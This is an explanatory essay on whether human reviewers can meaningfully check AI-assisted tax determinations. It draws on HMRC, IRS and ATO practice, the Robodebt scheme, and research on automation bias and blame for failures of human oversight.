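# Can a human supervisor meaningfully check tax determinations made by AI?

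## How AI enters a tax determination and where a person checks it

A tax determination is an official decision that sets what a taxpayer owes, gets back or must pay as a penalty. Some determinations require only dates and arithmetic, while others depend on whether an official believes the taxpayer's figures. Tax authorities such as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the United States and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) in the United Kingdom have long used computers to match records and print notices. They now also use software to estimate which returns are likely to be wrong, and have begun to try software that summarises documents and drafts text.

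Tax authorities mostly say that a person still decides. This reviewing officer must approve, change or reject the machine's output before it takes effect, an arrangement known as having a "human in the loop". How useful the review is depends a good deal on what the officer has to check, because a risk score, a calculation and a six-page summary of someone's bank statements each require a different kind of check.

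### Rules, scores and drafts

In a rule-based program, a programmer has written down each input and what follows from it. Nathwani (2024) gives a simplified example in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a paper for the Tax Law Review Committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London: if a taxpayer who has to file a return for 2023/24 has not done so by 31 January 2025, impose a £100 penalty and upload a notice. A program like this makes the same mistake every time the same facts come up. If the programmer typed too early a date, everyone who filed between that date and the real deadline gets a penalty, and one person can find the error for all of them by comparing the code with the statute. The program also cannot take account of a fact for which nobody wrote an input.

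Nobody can write a rule of that sort for tax evasion because, as Nathwani points out, the signs vary too much and the same sign can mean different things in different circumstances. Authorities train models on data instead. In supervised learning, the model learns patterns from past cases that people have labelled, such as audits that did or did not lead to more tax. In unsupervised learning, it looks for outliers and clusters in unlabelled data. Both methods usually produce a score or a ranking. Even when the model works as well as its builders hoped, some returns with high scores are correct and some with low scores are not. Unrepresentative training data can make this much worse, and the fault may go unnoticed for a long time because it is not in any single line of code.

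To check a score, an officer has to open the return and form her own view, because she cannot verify the score as she would a sum. It helps if the score comes with reasons. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Tax Authority Auditing, Enforcement, and Detection*, the law professor Byrnes (2026) contrasts a score of "94" alone with a lead that names the discrepancy, such as a declared payroll too small for the scale of the business.

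Language models, which generate text, can also hallucinate, producing output that reads as coherent and plausible but does not reflect the facts. The IRS (2026) warns employees about this in the AI governance chapter of its staff manual, and adds that the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. An officer who finds a mistake in one case therefore learns little about the next. She can catch an invented sentence by checking the file, where she will find nothing to support it. A fact that the summary leaves out is harder to catch, because nothing in the summary points to it.

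Authorities can also chain these tools together using an "agent", which is software that plans and carries out several steps with some autonomy. Byrnes describes one that gathers records, reconciles transactions, lists issues and routes the case for review. An IRS pilot is testing a similar agent that builds cases. If an agent fails to gather a record at the start, that record is missing from every later step.

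### One return, from filing to objection

Suppose a self-employed caterer in Leeds files her 2023/24 return on 14 March 2025, six weeks late, and claims expenses equal to most of her turnover.

The return first goes through selection. Nathwani understood from discussions with HMRC that the department mainly uses AI at this stage, to assess risk when a taxpayer files or asks for a repayment and to help choose cases for investigation. HMRC's Connect tool, developed in 2010 with help from BAE Systems, cross-checks what taxpayers declare against data from third parties. If the caterer's expenses look odd beside those of similar businesses, her return moves up the list of cases to consider. An officer then decides whether to open an enquiry, and signs only that decision. A mistake at this stage takes up the caterer's time and worries her, but it doesn't yet change her tax bill.

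Nobody signs off on the returns that the model ranks low, so if the model overlooks a kind of evasion, no person checks for it at this stage. Relatedly, Byrnes wants authorities to keep doing random or representative audits because they need to understand the whole population of taxpayers, not just the suspicious part.

During the investigation, the officer asks for records. Software can match bank deposits with invoices, extract clauses from contracts, find the relevant guidance and draft the letter to the taxpayer. The officer signs the request for information and, later, the account of the facts. Byrnes cautions that a mismatch may come from timing, classification, faulty third-party data or a lawful business reason. If the software lists £9,000 of deposits as undeclared sales when the money was a loan from the caterer's brother, an officer who reads only the list will not learn about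 the loan.

The determination follows selection and investigation. A British enquiry ends with a closure notice, in which the officer must state whether, in their opinion, the return needs amending and make any amendments needed. Software can work out the extra tax once somebody has settled the facts, and a language model could draft the reasons, but the assessment remains a legal decision. Byrnes argues for keeping this stage strictly separate from selection and investigation because each has its own legal authority, standard of evidence and consequences.

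The caterer will already have received a £100 penalty for filing late, quite possibly before any officer looked at her return. But a penalty for errors in the return requires somebody to judge how careless she was and how far she helped to correct them.

If she disagrees with any of this, she can make an objection, a formal request that the authority reconsider, before or instead of going to court. Software has reached this stage too. *IRS to Implement New AI Programs in Review Processes*, a note by the law firm Roetzel & Andress, describes AI agents from Salesforce that will help staff in the IRS's Office of Appeals, Chief Counsel's office and Taxpayer Advocate review documents from taxpayers, while people keep the final decisions. An objection is most useful when a different official reviews the evidence afresh, but that review is less independent than it seems if both officials work from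 summaries by the same software.

### Mechanical and discretionary decisions

Nathwani divides HMRC's powers into mechanical ones and discretionary ones, which require weighing several factors to reach a decision. A single section of an Act can grant both kinds. For example, section 9ZB of the Taxes Management Act 1970 lets an officer correct an arithmetical slip in a return, which is mechanical. It also lets the officer amend a return if they have reason to believe something in it is wrong, which requires judgement.

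Late-filing penalties are the standard example of a mechanical determination. The taxpayer owes £100 at the start. After three months HMRC adds £10 a day for 90 days, and after six months it adds the higher of £300 and 5% of the tax due. If the caterer had waited until the middle of August 2025 to file, she would have owed at least £1,300 in penalties. HMRC has to decide whether to charge some of these penalties, but it makes that decision once, as an institution, and then applies a formula. Drawing on several tribunal cases, including *HMRC v Donaldson*, Nathwani describes how computer programs identify the taxpayers who meet the criteria, calculate the amounts and send the notices.

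Even here, some decisions require judgement. After twelve months the percentage depends on whether the taxpayer deliberately withheld information. A taxpayer with a reasonable excuse can also get a late-filing penalty cancelled, but a person normally considers whether the excuse is reasonable only if the taxpayer raises it.

Other penalties are discretionary from the start. Someone who never told HMRC that they were liable to tax faces a penalty based on the revenue at risk. If they later come forward, HMRC must reduce it by an amount that reflects "the quality of the disclosure", though not below a statutory minimum. For failing to disclose a tax-avoidance scheme, the law allows a penalty of up to £600 a day, set at a level that seems right to deter others, or up to £1 million if the daily maximum seems too low. Some penalties combine fixed sums with discretion. A company that files late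 faces a fixed sum between £100 and £1,000, but the officer must set it at the amount which "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate".

Mechanical decisions are easier to review than discretionary ones because they have one right answer, which a checker who has the facts can find. Two careful officials may well reach different figures when a decision is discretionary. If an officer and a model disagree about how far to reduce a penalty, it is often unclear which of them is wrong, or whether either is.

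Nathwani argues that a rule-based program cannot exercise this kind of discretion because its programmers would have to foresee every relevant factor and fix its weight beforehand. A model trained on past penalties could produce a figure, but HMRC may not have had enough data to train one for some of these penalties. As of September 2024, the committee had seen no sign that HMRC let AI make purely discretionary decisions.

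### Ways of agreeing and disagreeing with a machine

An override is a decision by the reviewing officer that departs from the machine's output. A rubber stamp is an approval the officer would have given whatever the output was. Rubber stamps are hard to detect in statistics because identifying one requires knowing what the officer would have done with a different output. Suppose software proposes 1,000 assessments, of which 30 are wrong. An officer who signs everything approves all 1,000, while a perfect reviewer approves 970. The perfect reviewer therefore has a 97% approval rate, which may look alarming.

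A more informative measure is the detection rate, the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the officer finds and corrects. It is 100% for the careful officer here and zero for the other. Calculating it requires knowing independently which 30 assessments were wrong, and tax offices do not ordinarily have that information.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the officer follows a wrong output. For example, she adds the £9,000 to the caterer's income because it is on the list, even though the loan agreement is in the file. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which the officer misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, the caterer may have left a cash account off her return, and the officer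 does not open the statement that shows it.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. An officer who remembers one absurd flag may dismiss the next twenty good ones, and her high override rate will look like careful review. Training that makes officers more suspicious of software may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so a count of overrides cannot by itself show whether review has improved.

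### What the IRS uses, as far as the public can tell

Much of the public evidence on how a tax authority uses AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to the US Congress. GAO counted 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, compared with the 10 that the IRS had reported in August 2022. Of these, 77 (61%) were still in development. Tax compliance and fraud detection accounted for 43 of the 126, and only 18 of those 43 were in operation.

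Most known uses of AI select or prepare cases rather than decide them. According to GAO, the software in a typical compliance use gives a risk score or recommends an audit or investigation, and an official reviews that output and decides whether to go ahead. GAO found two exceptions, both involving identity theft. One program decides whether to grant relief to taxpayers whose accounts carry an earlier warning of identity theft. The other holds back a refund when a return looks suspicious, and an employee then decides whether to release the money. A later public inventory, released by the Treasury in January 2026, is consistent with this pattern. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that the inventory has 61 IRS entries, up from 49 a year earlier, and that one is a deployed tool that flags possible fraud for a person to review.

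It is less clear whether IRS agents already use AI to draft audit reports. GAO's report does not mention it; the staff tools it describes include meeting summaries, translation, document review and internal chatbots. The accounting firm EisnerAmper writes that revenue agents are "beginning to have access" to generative AI for first drafts of information requests and examination reports, which the agents then review and finalise. This is plausible, and GAO's examples could have left it out because 65 of the 126 entries were either sensitive or research projects exempt from publication, but the firm is the only source for it so far. The National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group, describes a more limited drafting tool that puts taxpayer notices into plainer language, which an official checks before they go out.

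GAO found at least one quality problem in each of 62 inventory entries, and several AI tools that help investigators build criminal cases were missing. The inventory also leaves out systems that follow only human-written rules, because the IRS manual's definition of AI excludes them. A program like the one HMRC uses for late-filing penalties would therefore not be listed, even though it comes closer to deciding a case than any risk score does.

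On paper, the IRS requires firm human checks on AI. Its manual presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it influences who faces an audit or which parts of a return the audit covers. High-impact uses need testing before deployment, training for the people involved, human oversight and a way to appeal. The responsible official can rebut the presumption by documenting why the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision, subject to higher-level review. Staff may not use any AI output for government business unless a person has directly reviewed its accuracy, and they may not use generative AI for binding determinations on taxpayer rights "without proper oversight". It is harder to say what counts as proper oversight, and the courts and data-protection law apply their own tests.

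The IRS now has fewer people to check AI's work. GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 20% of its staff in 2025, and Money (2026) reports that nearly a third of the audit staff has gone. The unit that does much of the work on AI lost 63 employees who supported AI, about a tenth of the unit. The team that governs AI across the agency lost over three-quarters of its staff and contractors, and it stopped quality reviews of the inventory early in 2025.

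Officials told GAO that the cuts will also affect the models. Fewer audits produce fewer results for training and correcting them. One official said that a model for ranking returns might never be used, because there may be nobody left to do the audits.

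## The case that human review protects the taxpayer

The assurance that an official still decides is only as valuable as what the official adds. An official can notice a fact missing from the data, judge whether a taxpayer acted reasonably, listen to an explanation and answer for the result. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) has set out this view at length. Supporters of this view often cite Robodebt, an Australian welfare-debt scheme.

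### What a person adds

In April 2025 Hirschhorn, one of the ATO's second commissioners (the rank just below its head), told a conference in Sydney that a person should make any decision that adversely affects a taxpayer's rights. In *Speech to UNSW 16th ATAX International Conference*, Hirschhorn (2025) argued that AI can link and summarise information faster than officials can, but that it cannot weigh what is fair in one taxpayer's circumstances and does not recognise when it should say that it lacks an answer.

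As part of his argument, he sorts tax data into six levels. The lowest level covers claims such as work expenses, where the taxpayer keeps the receipts and the ATO has no bulk data to compare them with. Third-level data can help identify risky returns but are not good enough to show to taxpayers. The ATO can put a figure into someone's return and presume it is correct only at the fifth level. A mismatch in third-level data gives an officer a reason to ask the taxpayer a question, but if a program turns the same mismatch straight into a bill, the taxpayer is not asked first.

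Hirschhorn also thinks officials should be suspicious of good results. Most people are honest, so a tool that seems to catch someone nearly every time is more likely to be wrong than to have uncovered mass evasion. He cites the UK Post Office scandal as an example of misplaced trust, in which faulty software led to the wrongful prosecution of over 900 sub-postmasters (Partis, 2025, *ATO ‘hypervigilant’ with oversight of AI activities, Hirschhorn assures practitioners*).

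Hirschhorn also wants an official to be able to tell taxpayers why the ATO acted, in terms they understand, even if software did the work. If the caterer in Leeds knows that her bill went up because of £9,000 in deposits, she can produce the loan agreement, which she wouldn't know to do if she were told only that the computer had flagged her.

He adds that even if AI one day passed a test of compassion, citizens would still want a human to make decisions with important effects on their lives. Evidence about error rates can't settle that point, because the preference would hold even if the machine were more accurate. But he offers no survey to support his claim about what people want.

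Tax lawyers tend to take a similar position on behalf of taxpayers. Mondaq's *Is The CRA Using Flawed AI To Audit You?*, a law-firm article for Canadian taxpayers, blames Robodebt on flawed assumptions and too little human oversight. It adds that Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate in the United States, has cited the scheme as a warning to tax authorities that rely on AI.

### What the ATO says its staff decide

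ATO officials describe the division of work between software and auditors in most detail for work-related deductions. Fish (2026) reports in *Second Commissioner Kirsten Fish's speech at the CPA Tax Forum 2026* that an audit of these claims involves an average of 147 pages of receipts, logbooks and other records. Software reads the pages, matches them to claims and suggests an order for reviewing them. An auditor then decides whether the deduction is valid. Watson (2026), in *Speech to The AI Summit Australia*, compares the software to an assistant who opens a shoebox of papers and sorts it. The case for human review is most persuasive here because the auditor can still check the original papers if she doubts the sorting, and she can spend the hours she saves on judging the claim.

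The ATO plans to use AI for more of the preparation. Fish describes a tool in development that would gather a taxpayer's history and map the facts to legislation, and the ATO is exploring software to help draft position papers and reasons. She names over-reliance as a risk and promises to always leave decisions that adversely affect taxpayers' rights to a person. She would also like AI to scan officers' decisions for inconsistencies that a person can then look into.

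In November 2026 the ATO again said that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine a taxpayer's obligations, as Santhebennur (2026) reports in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*. It was responding to a tax specialist who had questioned how it could issue more than 84,000 director penalty notices in 2024–25. These notices can make directors personally liable for their company's unpaid tax. The week before, Hirschhorn had told a Senate committee that the ATO had used AI for decades, but that this AI was separate from its data matching.

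That distinction narrows the assurance considerably. The senators were asking about letters to employers over unpaid contributions to workers' pensions, which the ATO bases on matched data. Accountants Daily's *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga* (2026) reports that a restructuring expert had pointed to over 30 letters threatening businesses with a risk of audit unless they paid or proved the data wrong. Tse (2026) reports in *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* that the ATO paused the letters to improve its processes after critics compared them with Robodebt. The underlying problem is large, as the ATO estimates that employers leave over 7 billion of 120 billion Australian dollars in pension entitlements unpaid each year. But a business that must pay or disprove a figure is already partway to a determination, and it cannot learn from the ATO's statement about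 AI whether anyone checked that figure.

In a report released in February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) judged the ATO's arrangements for adopting AI "partly effective". The ATO had 43 models of its own in production in May 2024. That August, 74% of its models in production lacked the completed data-ethics assessment that its own framework requires. ANAO found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models that the ATO had built and deployed since July 2023. The ATO also could not show that it had considered whether the data for its models on work-related expenses were fit for purpose, a check that Hirschhorn tells tax authorities to make.

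The ATO agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations and aimed to have organisation-wide monitoring by December 2026. ANAO's findings suggest that officers were using models whose performance the ATO did not regularly measure. They don't show that anyone received a wrong bill, because ANAO examined governance rather than individual decisions.

### Robodebt

Robodebt used tax-office data to recover welfare payments rather than tax. From July 2015 to November 2019, it raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this happened, and a law blog's post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reproduces much of its report's overview.

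The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers reported to the ATO. Each year it used to select about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to give more specific payment details. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

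Under Robodebt, the department set out to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It sent recipients their employer's figure and told them to go online to explain the discrepancy. If they did not respond, could not explain it or simply agreed with the figure, the system spread that income evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which the averaged income was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit. The law, however, based the benefit on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

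In a simplified example, a fruit picker earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights and nothing for the other sixteen. He claims benefit only when he is out of work. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100. His employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 for each of the 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | Picking fruit (10 fortnights) | Out of work (16 fortnights) |
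|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,300 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit he received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | he made no claim | $300 |
| False debt | $0 | $200 |

He owes nothing, but the system calculates an overpayment of 16 × $200 = $3,200. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, the bill comes to $3,520. The fortnights he worked do not offset this, because he drew no benefit in them. Answering honestly would not have helped him either, because if the letter asked him to confirm that he had earned $13,000 that year, he would have said yes, and the system would have averaged the figure without warning him.

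The employer's figure was good enough for an income-tax assessment, which needs the annual total, but it became unreliable when the department used it to work out fortnightly income. An expert report for the commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, notes that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. An officer with the fruit picker's file could have seen when he stopped and restarted his claim, and his payslips would have shown what he earned in the fortnights he claimed for.

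The department removed these checks deliberately, because most of the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Recipients now had to find payslips up to five years old themselves, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The letters left out the compliance division's telephone number. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the others. By late January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

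The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The government wrongly recovered $746 million, Partis reports, and later repaid it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

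Robodebt is strong evidence that removing officers can be dangerous, but little evidence of how many errors they would have caught. The older reviews covered only the most suspicious files, so comparing error rates before and after would be a poor measure of the officers' effect. Much of the fault also lay in the rule. A program that used actual fortnightly pay would not have produced the fruit picker's false debt, whether or not an officer checked it.

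### The staff who stayed

Critics of human review can point out that Robodebt always involved some staff, and that they did not stop it. The scheme started in 2015 with a manual version, which *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's (APSC) account of the inquiry, counts as part of Robodebt. Staff handled these cases, and when a recipient did not respond, they too relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt.

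Some officials saw the problem. In January 2017 the department's secretary told staff that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Canberra Times reports that a front-line worker, Ms Taylor, wrote back to tell the secretary that someone was misleading her. Macdonald (2023) notes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that others told the commission they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some of them left the public service. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, a tribunal struck down averaging in numerous individual appeals, but the department went on using it.

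Supporters of review can reply that officers such as Ms Taylor did notice the error, as reviewers are supposed to. But they lacked the power to act on it. Under the manual version, a recipient's failure to respond was enough to raise a debt, and under the online version the department told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website. Officials also kept information from one another. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission.

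The reply fits the record fairly well, but supporters who make it must accept that putting a person in the process is not a safeguard in itself. They also need to say in advance what the officer must have for a review to work. Otherwise they can explain any failed review by saying that the officer lacked something, and no failure will ever count as evidence against their view.

### Authority, information, time and willingness

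A supervisor needs the authority to reject the AI's output and have her decision stand. Since November 2025, assessors in Australia's aged-care system have had to use a tool that classifies people's eligibility for funding from data the assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the assessors could not override the tool, and that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had deteriorated were given less support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let humans override the tool, but as of July 2026 the lower house had not. The assessors' involvement may or may not satisfy a legal duty to include a person, but they could not change the tool's results.

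The supervisor also needs information from outside the machine's output: the return, the original documents and often the taxpayer's own account. The department's old compliance officers, for example, could demand pay details from an employer.

After September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. If an old-style review took three hours, checking every notice that way would have taken 60,000 hours a week, or 1,600 officers working 37.5 hours each. The ATO's 84,000 director penalty notices come to more than 330 every working day, so how well an officer can protect taxpayers there depends heavily on how many officers share the work.

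Finally, the officer must be willing to depart from the output, whether it overstates or understates the tax. Hirschhorn recalls an old article about tax spreadsheets, nearly all of which contain bugs. People look harder for a bug when their tax bill seems too high than when it is pleasantly low, so over the years the spreadsheet comes to understate the tax. He expects an AI to drift towards overstating it if the tax authority's staff query only the results that favour the taxpayer. An officer could have full authority, the whole file and enough time, and still check only the figures that cost the authority money. She could also give in to automation bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

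## The case that the machine decides and the officer only signs

Sceptics of human review do not have to assume that officers are careless. They can argue that even a careful officer will end up signing whatever the software proposes, because of the way her job is set up. The argument starts from three premises:

- The officer cannot cheaply tell which of the software's outputs are wrong.
- Departing from an output costs her more than agreeing with it.
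- The authority bought the system to save officers' time.

Suppose software drafts a closure notice that adds £9,000 to the Leeds caterer's income as undeclared sales, and the officer has several hundred such drafts to get through. If the officer signs them all unchecked, the software sets the tax bills, and taxpayers owe the same as they would without her. If she goes through everyone's bank statements herself, she will probably discover that the £9,000 was a loan from the caterer's brother, but the authority will save none of the time it bought the software to save.

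Or she could sign most of the drafts and change a few, but she alone would bear the risk of each change. If she takes out the £9,000 and the loan agreement later proves to be a forgery, the file will show that she overruled the software when it was right. If she leaves the money in and the loan was genuine, the file will show that she followed the usual procedure, and the caterer can still object. An officer who notices this will overrule the software less and less often. The sceptics conclude that an authority cannot have both real review and the saving, and that if it insists on the saving, its officers will sign without checking.

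### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidance papers, that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

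Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data-protection law does. Green objects that an agency can get round such a rule by adding someone who approves everything. Another fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. But Green reads the research as showing that people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

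The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm, that explanations sometimes lead people to trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists even after training.

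Green also thinks the task is badly conceived. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Green's main examples come from policing, courts and child welfare, so it is unclear how far they apply to tax. Some of them also show officials overruling the machine. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many errors by a tool that helps them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Judges in several American jurisdictions often depart from risk scores, usually to detain people whom the tool would release. Green counts this as a failure of oversight because the departures tend to make decisions worse, but those judges are clearly not just approving what the tool recommends. If officials' departures do more harm than good,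 that is a reason to let the machine decide, but it doesn't support the sceptics' complaint that the machine already does.

Green comes closest to the sceptics' dilemma in discussing *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court wanted the score to inform sentences without determining them, and it upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. A defender of the court could answer that a score can change the outcome of a close case while the judge still weighs everything else. But the judge would then have to know how much weight the score deserves in that case, and Green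 doubts that judges do.

Green also argues that oversight policies legitimize faulty systems. If officials distrust an algorithm so much that they want staff to override it often, he says, they should improve it or stop using it. A promise of human review lets them avoid that choice. It also lets them praise the system while playing down its role. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it merely a "second opinion" when critics objected.

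When something goes wrong, front-line staff get the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work. Green would require agencies to justify a system publicly before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works.

### Elish on misplaced blame

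*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error, and only some mentioned, far down the page, that the control room was badly designed.

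Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, is more relevant to tax. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A tax authority could unintentionally create the same situation. If its procedures require an officer to review every draft, then a draft that leaves out the caterer's loan agreement is within specification, and the error belongs to the officer who missed it.

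Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiries. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, and a wrong tax bill seldom gets that kind of attention. She also studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so her cases don't show that a tax official would face discipline or a lawsuit.

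Sceptics who use Elish's account also need to show that officers take a greater risk by departing from the machine's determination than by signing it, and her cases don't settle that. The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed for overriding an automatic system, but when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the blame quickly shifted to the safety driver for *failing* to override one. If officers can expect blame for the errors they let through as well as for their departures, signing isn't safe either.

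### The argument in tax

Tax scholars have made several of these points, mostly separately. Nathwani argues that when AI makes a discretionary decision by itself, it replaces the HMRC officer as the primary decision-maker. If the model is a black box, meaning nobody can trace how it got from the data to the answer, an officer who reviews the decision and explains it to the taxpayer can only reconstruct the reasons after the fact. Nathwani considers such explanations uncertain and unreliable.

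Daly (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, responds to such worries by pointing out that the true reasons for human decisions are hidden too. An employer can conceal why he dismissed someone, and a judge may not know her own biases. Daly thinks a letter produced with explanation software could tell taxpayers more about why an authority opened an audit than they learn now.

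Both discuss why a model reached its answer, but a reviewing officer mainly needs to know whether the answer is right. The loan agreement settles that for the £9,000, however opaque the software is. A risk score has no such document to check it against, so the officer can't find out whether it was right without doing the audit. Opacity therefore makes some errors hard to find, but it doesn't establish the sceptics' premise for tax determinations in general.

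The premise about saving time has more direct support. In *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (2025), Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne write that staff cuts and the growing difficulty of managing compliance have led tax authorities to adopt AI faster. Daly reports that in China, data matching and black-box models for reviewing simple returns cut officials' workload by 90%. Officials cannot keep a saving of that size if they also redo the returns. Byrnes goes further in lecture notes from August 2026, saying that tax authorities now hold more data than auditors can in practice analyse unaided. If so, officers could not redo everything the software does, even if their authority were willing to give up the saving.

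The tax literature is less settled on who bears the risk. A tax scholar writing on Austaxpolicy accepts that human review works only if officials can question the outputs, and warns that automation bias may undermine it. But the scholar's worry is that responsibility gets spread among developers, vendors, policymakers and officials, which is nearly the opposite of Elish's. Jericho Chambers' *Responsible AI in tax administration* fits her account better. It starts from the question of who can control a given risk, and assigns responsibility for the risks to do with impact and process predominantly to the participating tax official. By that test, an official who can't tell which outputs are wrong shouldn't be responsible for them.

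*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes the officer's position most fully, although it is not about tax. Staff remain responsible for their decisions, but their managers expect them to decide faster, using a system they did not choose and may only partly understand.

### Where the argument fails

The argument is valid only if "cannot cheaply tell" means that nothing on the file helps the officer choose which drafts to examine. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 proposed assessments are wrong. Assume that reworking a case takes as long as doing it without software and always reveals any error, and that signing takes no time. If the wrong drafts look like the rest, any 100 she reworks will include 3 wrong ones on average, so she catches 10% of the errors and gives up 10% of the time saved. If she reworks 500, she catches half the errors and gives up half the time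 saved. On these assumptions, the share of errors she can expect to catch always equals the share of the time saving she gives up.

Now suppose that 24 of the 30 wrong drafts are among 100 in which the software's total doesn't match the bank statement, and that she can see the mismatch at a glance. If she reworks only those 100, she catches 80% of the errors and gives up 10% of the saving, which mostly removes the dilemma.

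The argument is strongest when the software leaves out a fact, because the draft may contain no sign that anything is missing.

Green's claim that checking a prediction is harder than making one also doesn't apply to everything in a tax file. In the Australian audits of work-related deductions, software sorts an average of 147 pages, but an auditor can confirm that a receipt matches a claim by looking at one page. The software saves time in preparing the case, and checking the result uses up little of that time. Some authorities may also buy software for reasons other than saving time. Nathwani mentions its ability to detect hidden correlations, and an authority that wants better leads still benefits when officers investigate each one in full.

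The argument is also weaker where officers can easily override the machine and are expected to do so when they disagree. An authority can make overriding harder, for example by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval each time, as Green notes Allegheny County has done. It could instead ask officers to justify agreeing with the machine. A Spanish law article, *El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables* (2023), proposes a presumption that algorithmic decisions against a citizen are fallible, as a technique for human supervision. Under a rule like that, an officer who removed the £9,000 would be doing what her employer expected.

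An officer who risked nothing by departing from the machine's drafts would still catch only 10% of the errors if she reworked a random 10% of the drafts. The risk matters because it explains why she might stop looking for errors, or keep quiet about those she finds. Without that premise, a sceptic could still argue that review is thin, but not that officers will end up only signing.

An officer who always agrees with the software may still be making the decisions herself, because she may have examined every file and found the software right each time. To show that she only signs, the sceptics have to show that she would also have signed a wrong draft.

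### The empirical claims behind it

The argument therefore rests on several claims about how officers actually behave:

- **Officers miss most of the wrong outputs put in front of them.** Tests with known errors could show this to be false if reviewers found a large share of them in the time they normally have.
- **Officers cannot make up for this with experience.** If their hunches about which outputs to distrust were much better than chance, they could catch many errors by reworking a few files. For overrides to help taxpayers, officers would also have to be right more often than the software in the cases where they depart from it.
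- **Departing costs officers more than agreeing, and they respond to the difference.** Both parts could be false. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which court staff and web journalists avoided their algorithmic tools as much as they could and relied on their own judgement.
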